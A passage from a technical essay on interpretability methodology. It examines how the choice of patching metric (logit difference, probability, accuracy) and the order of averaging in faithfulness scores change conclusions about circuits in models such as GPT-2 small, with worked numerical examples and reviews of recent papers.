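The mean logit difference rises by 1, but the mean probability of the correct name falls by 0.107. In the first half of the prompts, that probability is already near 1 and rises only from 0.982 to 0.999, while in the second half it falls from 0.5 to 0.269. Since the patch corrupts the head, a researcher using logit differences would conclude that the head hurts the model on average, and a researcher using probabilities would conclude that it helps.

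Writing w for the weight p(1 − p), the approximation from above splits into two terms:

E[ wδ ] = E[w] E[δ] + Cov(w, δ)

The first term always has the sign of the average logit effect. The covariance is negative if the patch raises the logit more, or lowers it less, on prompts where the model is confident. In this example the first term is 0.134 and the covariance is −0.232, for a total of −0.099, close to the exact value of −0.107.

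The sign of the average effect can differ between metrics only if the patch raises the logit difference on some prompts and lowers it on others. A patch that lowers the logit difference on every prompt also lowers the mean probability, and it cannot raise accuracy. The ranking of components changes more easily between metrics. On the same prompts, suppose that patching component 1 lowers every logit difference by 1.6, patching component 2 lowers only the baseline-0 half, by 3, and patching component 3 lowers only the baseline-4 half, also by 3.

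| | Fall in mean logit difference | Fall in mean probability | Fall in accuracy, counting a tie as half correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | 1.6 | 0.199 | 0.25 |
| Component 2 | 1.5 | 0.226 | 0.25 |
| Component 3 | 1.5 | 0.125 | 0 |

Component 1 ranks first in logits and component 2 ranks first in probability, but their scores are similar, so the reversal may not matter much. The choice of metric matters more when comparing components 2 and 3. They have the same average effect in logits, but patching component 2 lowers probability nearly twice as much, and patching component 3 changes no answers.

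The pooled log-odds effect is an increasing function of the patched mean probability, so it always has the same sign as the change in mean probability and, on a fixed set of prompts, gives the same ranking. In the sign-reversal example, the pooled effect is −0.50, although the per-prompt log-odds effects average +1.

### Zhang and Nanda's comparison

Zhang and Nanda used denoising to test how much the choice of metric matters in real models. In one experiment, they had GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, complete factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". At each token, they restored the outputs of five adjacent MLP layers at a time (MLP layers process each token separately). Earlier work had suggested that the model looks up the fact at the last token of the subject, so they divided the total effect at that token by the total effect at the subject's middle tokens.

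When the corrupted prompt named another landmark, the ratio was 4.33 in probability and 1.22 in logit difference. When the prompt was corrupted by adding random noise to the vectors that represent the subject, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77. With noise, the last token therefore matters more than the middle ones when measured by probability but less when measured by logit difference, so the choice of metric reverses their ranking in a real model.

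The experiment does not show how much of the gap comes from the curve. GPT-2 XL had an accuracy of only 49% on these prompts, so its confidence, and therefore the weights p(1 − p), probably varied a lot. But Zhang and Nanda measured the probability of the correct token among the whole vocabulary, so a patch that made every city more likely by the same factor would raise that probability without changing the logit difference between two cities. Such patches may account for some of the gap.

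Their second experiment concerned the two heads in the IOI circuit that push GPT-2 small away from the correct name, head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11. With a corruption that swapped the names, logit difference detected both heads, but probability missed the one in layer 11.

Probability can miss harmful heads because it cannot fall below zero. In the corrupted runs, the original correct name had an average probability of 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. A harmful head counted as detected if its effect was below −0.027, two standard deviations from the mean effect. The head in layer 11 scored −0.022, which missed the threshold even though the head had removed about three quarters of the available probability. When three unrelated names replaced the original ones, the average probability was 0.0005. Probability then detected neither harmful head, but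 logit difference could still detect them.

Zhang and Nanda conclude that researchers should generally avoid probability as a metric. Its floor at zero is a good reason to avoid it in denoising, which starts from a corrupted prompt where the correct answer is already unlikely. The floor matters less in noising, now the default. Noising starts from the clean prompt, where the correct answer's probability averages 49% on IOI sentences, and corrupting a harmful head raises that probability, so the effect can be seen.

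With swapped names, the two metrics detected the same number of heads in each of the other four groups that Zhang and Nanda examined, so the choice of metric affected only one head.

### The case for logits, and where it weakens

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logits because the logit difference is close to a linear function of the running sum to which each head adds its vector. A head can therefore easily add 1 to the logit difference, but it cannot easily add 20 percentage points to a probability, because the change in probability also depends on what the rest of the model has contributed. They imagine a head that always subtracts 1 from the logit of any repeated name. In IOI, this head adds 1 to the logit difference on every sentence, but its effect on the probability varies from sentence to sentence. They note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by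 40.

In one patching experiment, GPT-2 medium completes "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The rank of the correct answer jumps around layer 15, where its logit overtakes the last competitors. Its probability jumps around layer 17, where the logit difference rises only modestly. Its log-probability barely changes after layer 17 because the correct answer is already the top guess. The choice of metric can therefore change the depth at which the decisive computation appears to happen.

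Additivity also helps when comparing heads. Suppose the logit difference would be 0 without two particular heads, and each adds 2. Either head alone raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.88, and adding the other raises it to 0.98. On the probability scale, each head seems to contribute 0.38 when the other is absent and 0.10 when it is present, which makes them look partly redundant. In logits, each contributes 2 in both cases.

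Measuring effects in logits removes only the interaction that comes from the final conversion to probabilities. Other interactions remain because the model rescales the running sum before computing logits, and because later layers respond to earlier heads. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured these interactions on 1,000 IOI prompt pairs. Corrupting the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and corrupting the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. Corrupting all 144 heads together lowered it by 3.68, whereas additive effects would have lowered it by 6.19. Heimersheim and Nanda's claim that most patching effects are additive in logits may hold for many single heads and small patches, but it is inaccurate for these large groups of heads.

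On a corrupted prompt, the model favors the wrong name, so a patch can raise the logit difference just by damaging the computation. If the damage makes both names equally likely, the logit difference rises to 0. On the corrupted TransformerLens prompt, it would go from −3.20 to 0, almost half of the way back to the clean value of 3.34, although the patch restored nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend also checking the logits or log-probabilities of the individual answers. A drop for "John" without a rise for "Mary" suggests this kind of damage.

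### What studies used in 2025 and 2026

Most recent work on circuits follows this advice. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, measures faithfulness by logit difference and cites Zhang and Nanda's evidence for the choice. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports a competition scored the same way. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, uses logit difference by default in its studies, and *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes logit-difference recovery as standard practice. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) calls logit difference the generally recommended metric, but adds that no single combination of corruption method and metric recovers the full IOI circuit.

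When a prompt has more than one wrong answer, researchers need to choose what to subtract. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) takes the logit of the model's original confidence class minus the mean logit of the nine alternatives. Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, used four-option multiple-choice questions and subtracted the mean logit of all four options, including the correct one, from the correct option's logit. This gives exactly three quarters of the difference between the correct option's logit and the mean of the other three, so both metrics rank components the same way.

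Both papers also report a threshold metric. The first uses the share of trials in which the model's top token changes, and the second checks whether the correct option becomes the top one. Poonia and Jain also used a threshold to select their prompts. They patched only questions that the model answered correctly under one persona, such as "good student", and incorrectly under another. In their data, swapping personas usually changed the probability of the correct answer very little, so the model was probably close to undecided on the selected questions. Their average weights these questions equally but largely leaves out questions that the model answers confidently.

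Papers still use probability when the correct answer is a set of tokens. In the greater-than task, for example, the model completes the end year of an event, and any year after the start year is correct. *Beyond Patching* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all correct years and subtracts the total for the incorrect ones. It reports probability difference as well as logit difference, on the grounds that probability difference is bounded between −1 and 1 and easier to compare across prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) uses logit difference when each answer is a single token and probability difference otherwise.

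However, a logit difference can also be defined for sets of answers, as the logarithm of the ratio between the two sets' summed probabilities. It weights shifts equally, just as the logit difference between two single answers does. A bounded metric keeps values in a comparable range, but equal changes can still mean different things at different baselines.

Some studies score a patch by the probability of one word. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) uses this metric to find heads that represent a relation such as "opposite of", restoring their activations in prompts with scrambled examples. This is denoising, so Zhang and Nanda's floor applies wherever the expected word has almost no probability in the corrupted run. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why telling a model not to use a word can backfire, and measures how patching changes the probability of the forbidden word. Probability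 is a sensible metric there because the question is how likely the model is to break the instruction.

Other studies compare whole output distributions. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, combine such a measure with the margin between the correct token and its strongest competitor, and use each to answer a different question. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, use a ratio of two KL divergences and the overlap between the ten most likely tokens. They wanted to know whether the model read "bank" as a riverbank or a financial institution, so they had no pair of right and wrong answers to compare. KL divergence can also be infinite in practice. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*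 found infinite values for Pythia-160M, a small language model, because rounding turned some token probabilities into exact zeros.

*Weight Patching* (2026) finds nearly identical heatmaps for Llama-3.1-8B with KL divergence and with a measure of similarity between internal vectors. This is one of two results from 2026 that might suggest the choice of metric makes little difference. The comparison covers one task and is visual, so it could miss changes in the order of the middle-ranked heads.

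*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) reports that the relative errors of attribution patching, which uses gradients to approximate patching effects, differ by at most 0.03% between probability and log-probability. The weights imply this for small shifts on a single prompt, because changing the metric multiplies the true effect and the approximation error by the same slope, which cancels in the relative error. The slopes do not cancel when a researcher averages effects over prompts with different slopes.

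### Which question each metric answers

Users of a language model see its words, not its logits. If the model samples its answers and no sampling setting reshapes the distribution, the mean probability of the correct name is the share of correct answers users can expect. In the sign-reversal example, a patch that raises the mean logit difference by 1 would give them about 11 more wrong answers per 100. If the model always outputs its most likely token, the share of correct answers is its accuracy instead. Either measure reflects what users experience only if the prompts resemble the ones they write, and the probability must also be computed over the full vocabulary.

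Mean probability is a worse guide than the logit difference to what a component computes. A head that copies names equally strongly in every sentence should get the same score in every sentence, whether or not other heads have already made the answer nearly certain. The logit difference comes closer to this. However, it also gives full weight to a change from 4 to 7, which users would rarely notice. That change can still matter when the stakes are high, because it cuts the error rate from about 18 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000.

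We would therefore start with the logit difference for exploration, as Heimersheim and Nanda do. They consider accuracy more suitable for confirming a circuit, when the question is whether the model still gets the answer right. They also recommend recording several metrics side by side, which takes little extra compute because one patched run supplies the logits for all of them. If mean logit difference and mean probability give conflicting results for a head, the next step is to plot its per-prompt effects in logits against the clean logit difference. In the sign-reversal example, this plot would show that the patch helps on prompts where the model is confident and hurts where it is undecided.

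## Normalised scores: ratio of averages or average of ratios

An effect in logits is hard to interpret without a baseline. A drop of 0.5 in the logit difference is minor for a model that starts at 4, but it is half of the original difference for a model that starts at 1. Researchers therefore often divide by the intact model's logit difference and report a percentage. A circuit's faithfulness is the percentage of the original logit difference that remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Over many prompts, researchers can either average the logit differences and then divide, or calculate a percentage for each prompt and average those. The two methods can give very different results.

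### How each order weights the prompts

Let M be the full model's logit difference on a prompt, and F the logit difference on the same prompt after the ablation. The two possible scores are

ratio of averages = E[F] / E[M]

average of ratios = E[F / M]

Let r = F / M be the share recovered on one prompt. Since F = M r,

E[F] / E[M] = E[M r] / E[M]

The ratio of averages is therefore a weighted average of the per-prompt ratios, with weights proportional to M. A prompt with a baseline of 4 gets 40 times the weight of a prompt with a baseline of 0.1. The same kind of weights make the risk ratio collapsible.

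The average of ratios gives every ratio the same weight, so the same change in logits counts for more when M is close to zero. If the ablation changes the logit difference by e, then r = 1 + e / M. A change of 0.2 logits moves r by 5 percentage points when M is 4 and by 200 percentage points when M is 0.1. In the ratio of averages, the same change counts equally on every prompt.

Two prompts are enough to show the difference.

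| | Baseline M | After ablation F | Ratio F / M | Weight in the ratio of averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% | 97.6% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 300% | 2.4% |
| Mean | 2.05 | 1.65 | 188% | |

The ratio of averages is 1.65 / 2.05, or 80%, which suggests that the circuit loses a fifth of the behaviour. The average of ratios is 188%, which suggests that the circuit nearly doubles it. The 80% almost entirely reflects prompt 1. The 188% isn't representative of either prompt, and it results from a 0.2-logit change on prompt 2 that raises the two-name probability from 52% to 57%.

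The gap between the scores has a simple form:

E[F] / E[M] = E[r] + Cov(M, r) / E[M]

The ratio of averages and the average of ratios are equal if the share recovered is uncorrelated with the baseline. If the circuit recovers a larger share where the baseline is small, the average of ratios is higher.

The order of averaging and dividing also matters for ranking individual heads. Suppose that, on these two prompts, patching head A lowers the logit difference by 1 on prompt 1 only, and patching head B lowers it by 0.1 on prompt 2 only. Dividing the mean effects by the mean baseline gives 24% for A and 2.4% for B, the same ranking as the raw effects. Averaging the per-prompt percentages gives 12.5% for A and 50% for B, which reverses the ranking.

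### Baselines near zero and below it

If the baseline of prompt 2 were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the average of ratios would rise from 188% to 1,538%, while the ratio of averages would move only from 80% to 82%. Adding prompts may not stabilise the average of ratios. If the baselines follow a normal distribution, and F does not shrink to zero along with M, then E[F / M] has no finite value. A larger sample is more likely to contain a baseline very close to zero, so the average does not converge as prompts are added.

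When the baseline is negative, the model gives the wrong answer a higher logit than the right one, as GPT-2 small did on 0.7% of Wang and colleagues' IOI sentences. The percentage is then misleading. If M is −2 and the ablation moves the logit difference to −3, the model favours the wrong answer more strongly than before, but the ratio is 150%. If the ablation moves the logit difference to 2, the right answer now has the higher logit, but the ratio is −100%.

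The ratio of averages gives a negative weight to any prompt whose baseline has the opposite sign to the average baseline, E[M], so it can fall outside the range of the per-prompt ratios. With baselines of 4 and −2 and ablated values of 3 and −3, the per-prompt ratios are 75% and 150%, but the ratio of averages is 0 / 1, or 0%. If positive and negative baselines nearly cancel, which can happen on tasks the model can barely do, E[M] is close to zero and the ratio of averages is unstable too.

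Many papers also subtract the score of an empty circuit, as *MIB* does:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

In this formula, m is the logit difference, C is the circuit, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. If the ablation uses activations from the corrupted prompt, m(∅) is the logit difference on that prompt. In the TransformerLens tutorial, where the corrupted prompt favours the other name, the clean logit differences range from 1.72 to 5.77, while the denominators m(N) − m(∅) range from 6.51 to 8.37. Subtracting m(∅) therefore keeps these denominators well away from zero. The subtraction helps less when the corrupted prompt contains three unrelated names, because little in that prompt favours either original name and m(∅) should be close to zero.

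Scores that subtract the corrupted baseline are not comparable with scores that don't. On the tutorial prompt with a clean logit difference of 3.34 and a corrupted one of −3.20, a circuit with a logit difference of 1.67 would score 50% without the subtraction and 74% with it.

### The IOI circuit, prompt by prompt

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested how much such choices matter for the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues got their figure of 87% by averaging the logit differences before dividing. Miller and colleagues instead calculated a percentage for each prompt and then averaged the percentages, which gave substantially higher scores. By the covariance formula, this means the circuit must recover a larger share on prompts where the full model's preference for the correct name is weak.

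The order of the names also affected the score. The correct name comes first in ABBA prompts, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", and second in BABA prompts, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave an apple to". The circuit scored consistently higher on BABA prompts under both ways of averaging, so a data set with a larger share of them would make the same circuit look more faithful.

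The interquartile range of the scores for single prompts reached 50 percentage points, and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit performs the task faithfully on average but not on many individual prompts. They argue that a good circuit's scores should also have low variance, since otherwise its average may come partly from scores far above 100% offsetting scores below zero.

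Small denominators probably explain the outliers. If the full model's logit difference on a prompt is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the circuit scores 20,000%. One such prompt among 1,000 adds about 20 percentage points to the average of ratios.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* supports this explanation with a different task, in which GPT-2 small chooses between singular and plural verbs. The researchers searched for a separate circuit for each prompt, so averaging over prompts could not cause a bad fit. They measured unfaithfulness, the distance of the ratio from 1. For one prompt, it was 0.267 with a circuit of 31 connections but rose to around 80 as they added more connections. Extreme values usually occurred when baselines were near zero. The unnormalised gap between circuit and model instead tended to be larger on prompts with large baselines.

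They call this variance largely benign, which is convincing for the outliers but less so for the middle half of the IOI prompts. At the mean IOI baseline of 3.56, a range of 50 percentage points corresponds to about 1.8 logits. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead of whole heads, keeping the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%. Small denominators don't explain this result either, because a few extreme ratios cannot move a median that far.

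Small-baseline scores partly reflect real differences between prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* finds that when the model's behaviour is weaker on a prompt, the contributions of the most important connections shrink most, while the many minor contributions change little. A circuit of fixed size then omits a larger share of the total. The percentage correctly reflects this larger share, but not the small absolute size of the omitted amount.

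### What benchmarks and recent papers compute

*MIB* defines its score with the subtracted ratio above. The formula alone does not specify whether to average before or after dividing, because m could be the logit difference on one prompt or the mean over a data set. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) uses the same ratio and states that each term is an average over the data set. *Beyond Patching* also averages over prompt pairs before dividing. Its recovery score starts at 1 and falls to 0 as more heads receive corrupted activations, so a lower score means a better ranking of heads.

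*The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of how language models check arithmetic, instead averages the per-prompt percentages. It uses this average to choose the circuit, starting with the 100 highest-scoring connections and adding 20 at a time until average faithfulness is between 99% and 101%. With 1,000 prompts, a single ratio that is off by 1,000 percentage points moves the average by 1 point, which can be enough to stop the search or prolong it.

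*MIB* also combines faithfulness scores at ten circuit sizes into two summary measures. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and 0 is best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* adopts both, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports CMD for Llama 3.1. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) reports both but objects that CMD penalises methods for including components they correctly identify as harmful.

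CMD takes the absolute distance of faithfulness from 1 at each circuit size, so a circuit that is too weak at one size cannot offset one that is too strong at another. Prompts can still offset each other if faithfulness is a ratio of averages. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 on two prompts, and the circuit produces 2 on one and 6 on the other. The ratio of averages is 100%, so this circuit adds nothing to CMD, although it is off by 50% on both prompts.

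Normalised scores sometimes fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) explain in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that a score above 1 means the circuit outperforms the full model, and a score below 0 means it does worse than the empty circuit. This interpretation holds only when the denominator is positive.

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, found faithfulness values of 0.20 and 3.48 for two circuits that process temporarily ambiguous sentences, such as "After the politician signed the bill", which could continue with a comma or with "was". They treat large deviations from 1 as a sign that the circuits lack important features. They may be right, but the baseline could also be small because two readings compete in such sentences, and the ratio alone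 is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

### Remedies and what they discard

The remedies can give different results even on a few prompts. Suppose we add three prompts to the earlier two, and the new ones have baselines of 5, 3 and 2 and ablated values of 4, 3 and 2.4. The five per-prompt ratios are then 75%, 80%, 100%, 120% and 300%.

| Summary | Result | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
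| Ratio of averages | 90% | Differences between prompts, and most of the information from small baselines |
| Average of ratios | 135% | The size of each change in logits |
| Median ratio | 100% | How far the extreme prompts are from the middle |
| Average of ratios without baselines below 0.5 | 94% | Prompts on which the model is nearly undecided |
| Mean absolute gap | 0.52 logits | The direction of the gap and its size relative to the behaviour |
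| Agreement with the model's choice | 100% | The size of the gap |

A median resists outliers, but it can look perfect even when many prompts fit badly. Unlike the mean, the median over all prompts is generally not a weighted average of the medians for each template.

Leaving out small baselines requires a cut-off, and the result depends on it. Raising the cut-off in the example from 0.5 to 2.5 lowers the score from 94% to 85%. The excluded prompts are also the ones where a small change in logits is most likely to change the answer. *MIB* uses a related filter in another part, where it tests whether internal features represent particular concepts and leaves out prompts that the model gets wrong. Applying that filter to faithfulness would remove negative baselines but keep those just above zero, and the score would no longer cover the model's mistakes.

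Unnormalised differences avoid division. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) gives the mean absolute or squared difference between the model's score and the circuit's as examples of a faithfulness metric. Taking the absolute value or square on each prompt prevents gaps of opposite sign from cancelling. Both signs can occur because, as *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) points out, the circuit's logit difference can be larger or smaller than the model's. In the example, the mean signed gap is −0.28 logits, about half the size of the mean absolute gap. Unnormalised differences are harder to compare across models, since a gap of 0.5 logits means different things for models with different baselines. *MIB* prefers a ratio because it gives 0 and 1 a fixed meaning.

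*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) checks on each prompt whether the circuit gives the same answer as the full model, even if that answer is wrong. This works for baselines of any size or sign. However, a circuit that reduces every logit difference from 4 to 0.1 would still match the model's answer on every prompt.

For most purposes, we would report the ratio of averages and show the spread around it. The spread should not come from the per-prompt ratios, which would bring the small denominators back. Dividing each prompt's gap by the mean baseline avoids this:

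score on one prompt = 1 + (F − M) / E[M]

These scores average exactly to the ratio of averages. In the example they are 65%, 65%, 100%, 114% and 107%, with a mean of 90%, and the prompt with a baseline of 0.1 no longer stands out. However, they can hide a change in the model's answer. If the ablation moved that prompt from 0.1 to −0.1, the model would switch to the wrong name, but the prompt would still score 93%. Reporting the agreement rate alongside the spread would reveal such cases.

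## Inspecting per-prompt effects: what an average can hide or create

Even with the metric and normalisation fixed, an average effect can mislead in four ways. Effects of opposite sign can cancel. If a component has a large effect on only a few prompts, its average can fall below the threshold for selecting components. Large effects on a few prompts can also raise the average enough to make a component look important on all prompts. Finally, the average can change with the mix of prompts even though the model is the same.

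### Three components on 1,000 prompts

Suppose a researcher patches three components on 1,000 prompts, which fall into groups of 600, 300 and 100. A positive effect here means that corrupting the component lowers the logit difference, so the component helps the model. (This is the reverse of the sign of S.)

| | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the 600 prompts | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
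| Effect on the 300 prompts | 0.5 | 0 | −2 |
| Effect on the 100 prompts | 0.5 | 5 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mean absolute effect | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 1.5 | 1.34 |

Component 3 affects 900 of the 1,000 prompts, but its average effect is zero because the 600 effects of 1 cancel the 300 effects of −2. On a heatmap of averages, its cell would look the same as the cell of a head that has no effect on any prompt.

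Components 1 and 2 would have the same colour on the heatmap. If the researcher keeps only components with an average above 0.6, both drop out, even though component 2 has the largest effect in the table. If the threshold is 0.4, both stay in, and the researcher may describe component 2 as important for the task in general, although it does nothing on 90% of the prompts.

Suppose a second researcher studies the same model with 100, 300 and 600 prompts in the three groups. Component 1 still averages 0.5, but component 2's average rises to 3 and component 3's falls to −0.5, which makes component 3 look harmful. Comparing averages between two tasks or two models can mislead in the same way if the prompt mixes differ.

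None of the other summaries in the table is a safe replacement for the average. The mean absolute effect identifies component 3 but does not distinguish components 1 and 2. The median misses component 2. The mean and standard deviation together separate these three components, but they would not separate component 2 from a component with an effect of 2 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half. Both have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, although the latter affects every prompt. A histogram of the per-prompt effects, coloured by group, would show all of these patterns and needs no extra model runs.

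A circuit containing everything except component 3 would still score 100% on the ratio of averages, because its losses on the first group offset its gains on the second. But it would match the model on only a tenth of the prompts. Plotting the per-prompt spread, as Miller and colleagues did for the IOI circuit, would reveal this mismatch.

### A narrow interval for the mean

A confidence interval around an average effect does not show how effects are distributed across prompts. The standard error of a mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of prompts. For component 2 it is 1.5 / √1,000, or 0.047, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.41 to 0.59, if the prompts are random draws from a population with the same mix of effects. No prompt has an effect inside that interval, since every effect is either 0 or 5.

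With 100,000 prompts, the interval would shrink to between 0.49 and 0.51, but the standard deviation would still be 1.5. The interval measures how precisely the researcher knows the mean, not whether the effect is uniform. For component 3, the interval is −0.08 to 0.08, which could be mistaken for strong evidence that the component does nothing.

Small prompt sets can miss a rare effect. A random sample of eight prompts, the number used in the TransformerLens tutorial, has a 43% chance of including none from the third group. Component 2 would then have a measured effect of exactly zero on every prompt, so even the per-prompt effects would not show that anything was missed. With 50 prompts, the chance of missing the group is about 0.5%.

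### Absolute values before or after averaging

Exact patching needs a separate model run for every component and prompt. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between components, or edges, so automated methods usually approximate. Attribution patching estimates an effect as

(corrupted activation − clean activation) · (gradient of the metric on the clean prompt)

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for all edges on one prompt pair. To rank edges by importance regardless of sign, a researcher must take absolute values either before or after averaging over pairs. For component 3, taking them before averaging gives 1.2, while taking them after gives 0.

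Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, take the absolute value on each pair and then average. So do Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, although they define a component's contribution the other way round, as the absolute value of its mean effect. They changed the order deliberately because they found that effects often cancel across IOI prompts. To measure this, they define a cancellation ratio:

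1 − |Σ S| / Σ |S|

The sums run over prompt pairs. The ratio is 0 if all effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely, so component 3 scores 1 and the other two score 0. The ratio therefore detects cancellation but not the concentration of component 2's effect. Kramár and colleagues plotted the ratio for several sizes of the Pythia language models, but did not test how many components they would have missed by using a signed average.

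The order matters even when a method selects edges by absolute score. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) selects edges this way to keep components that hurt performance, noting that picking the highest signed scores would give a better-performing circuit but discard those components. Selection by absolute score protects a component that hurts performance on most prompts. If the scores are signed averages, however, it doesn't protect component 3, whose average is 0.

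Taking absolute values before averaging can also mislead, because random errors that tend to cancel in a signed average instead make components look important. Suppose every estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A component with no effect on any prompt would then have a mean absolute score of 0.80, and component 1 would have 0.90. The signed averages over 1,000 prompts would usually be within 0.06 of the true values, 0 and 0.5. Both numbers are therefore worth keeping, especially when the scores are approximate.

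### Cancellation across token positions

Scores can also cancel within a single prompt. An edge acts at every token position, and automated methods commonly add its scores over positions before comparing edges. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for example, sums signed scores this way.

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured how much the ranking of edges in GPT-2 small on IOI changes when positive and negative scores can cancel across positions. They ranked the edges once by adding absolute scores over positions, and once by adding signed scores over positions and taking the absolute value of each prompt's total. Of the top 1% of edges, 17.1% differed between the two rankings, or about 56 of 325. As a control, they applied the same rule to different subsets of the data, and only 3.9% differed. For the top 10% of edges, 12.1% differed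 between the two rankings and 2.3% differed in the control.

Both rankings take absolute values before summing over prompts, so cancellation between prompts does not affect these figures. Haklay and colleagues propose scoring each position separately, or each labelled span (such as the subject) when prompts differ in length. On the greater-than task, this gave circuits with similar faithfulness and far fewer edges. But their formula for spans averages signed scores over prompts, so an edge that behaves like component 3 would still score zero.

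They also report a problem they call overestimation, in which an edge with small scores at many positions outranks an edge with one large score. To measure it, they replaced the sum of absolute scores over positions with the maximum, which changed 17.5% of the top 1% of edges, compared with 3.6% for the control. Overestimation is less clearly an error, because an edge with small effects at many positions may matter just as much in total, as component 1 does compared with component 2.

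*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports less cancellation for prompts with a repeated prefix. Summing signed attributions over positions cancelled only 7–13% of the total absolute attribution. Between 64% and 74% of the attribution was at the position where the model makes its prediction, which left less at other positions to cancel it. The two results are compatible, because individual edges can move many places in the ranking even when the total shrinks by only a tenth.

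### How much exact effects vary in GPT-2 small

The three components above are invented, and real effects may vary less across prompts. The best measurements so far come from Méloux and colleagues, who computed the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on individual prompts and found standard deviations that were often about half the mean. Their paper is inconsistent about which task they used. The main text restricts the exact analysis to IOI, but the plot beside it is labeled Greater-Than, an appendix has a matching plot for IOI, and the limitations section mentions both tasks. They most likely ran the analysis on both.

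A ratio of 0.5 between standard deviation and mean is substantial, but much smaller than component 2's ratio of 3. If an edge's effects were normally distributed with a ratio of 0.5, only about 2% of prompts would have an effect of the opposite sign. So the result is good evidence that effects vary in size, but it does not show that they typically cancel. An edge like component 3 would have a very large ratio, because its mean is close to zero.

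Gradient approximations look worse. With edge attribution patching, the standard deviation of the scores was often larger than their mean. If the two were equal and the scores were normally distributed, 16% of the scores would have the opposite sign from the mean.

Méloux and colleagues then tested whether the selected circuits were stable. They resampled the prompts with replacement 100 times, searched for a circuit each time with a refined version of attribution patching, and compared the circuits in pairs. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either, and it averaged 0.561. At that overlap, two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges.

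This average covers eight combinations of model and task, with scores from 0.33 to 1.00. GPT-2 small scored 0.67 on IOI and 1.00 on subject-verb agreement, but for the latter the default settings returned a circuit with a single edge.

Low overlap alone does not prove that effects differ meaningfully between prompts, because small changes in the data can change which of several edges with nearly equal averages pass the threshold. It is also puzzling that resampled data sets gave an overlap of only 0.561, while newly generated data sets gave 0.790 and paraphrased prompts gave 0.799. If the data sets were of equal size and came from the same population, resampled sets should differ from each other about as much as new ones do. The experiments probably differed in some other respect, so 0.561 may overstate the instability due to sampling alone.

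Changing the rule for combining scores gives a more direct hint of uneven effects. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on IOI, switching from the sum to the median, with the other settings unchanged, replaced a circuit of seven edges with one of six. The two circuits shared only two edges, an overlap of 0.182. In GPT-2 small, the two rules gave identical circuits. Sums and medians rank edges differently when some scores are skewed across prompts, as component 2's are. Because the scores are approximate, though, the cause may be approximation error rather than the model.

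### Prompt, corruption or approximation error

Measured effects can vary between prompt pairs for three reasons. The component may matter more on some clean prompts. For the same clean prompt, it may matter more with some corrupted prompts than with others. And an approximation may be wrong by different amounts. For clean prompt i and its j-th corrupted prompt, let

exact effect = μ + a_i + b_ij

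approximate effect = exact effect + e_ij

Here μ is the overall average, a_i is the deviation due to the clean prompt, b_ij is the further deviation due to the corrupted prompt drawn for it, and e_ij is the approximation error, which is absent in exact patching.

With one corrupted prompt per clean prompt, a_i and b_ij always appear together, so nobody can tell them apart. *MIB* assigns one fixed corrupted prompt to each clean prompt so that every method gets the same test. This is sensible for a benchmark, but it means the data can't be used to separate a_i from b_ij.

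Drawing several corrupted prompts for each clean prompt solves this.

1. Compute the exact effect for, say, five corrupted prompts per clean prompt.
2. Calculate the variance of the five effects around their own mean, and average this over clean prompts. The result estimates the variance of b.
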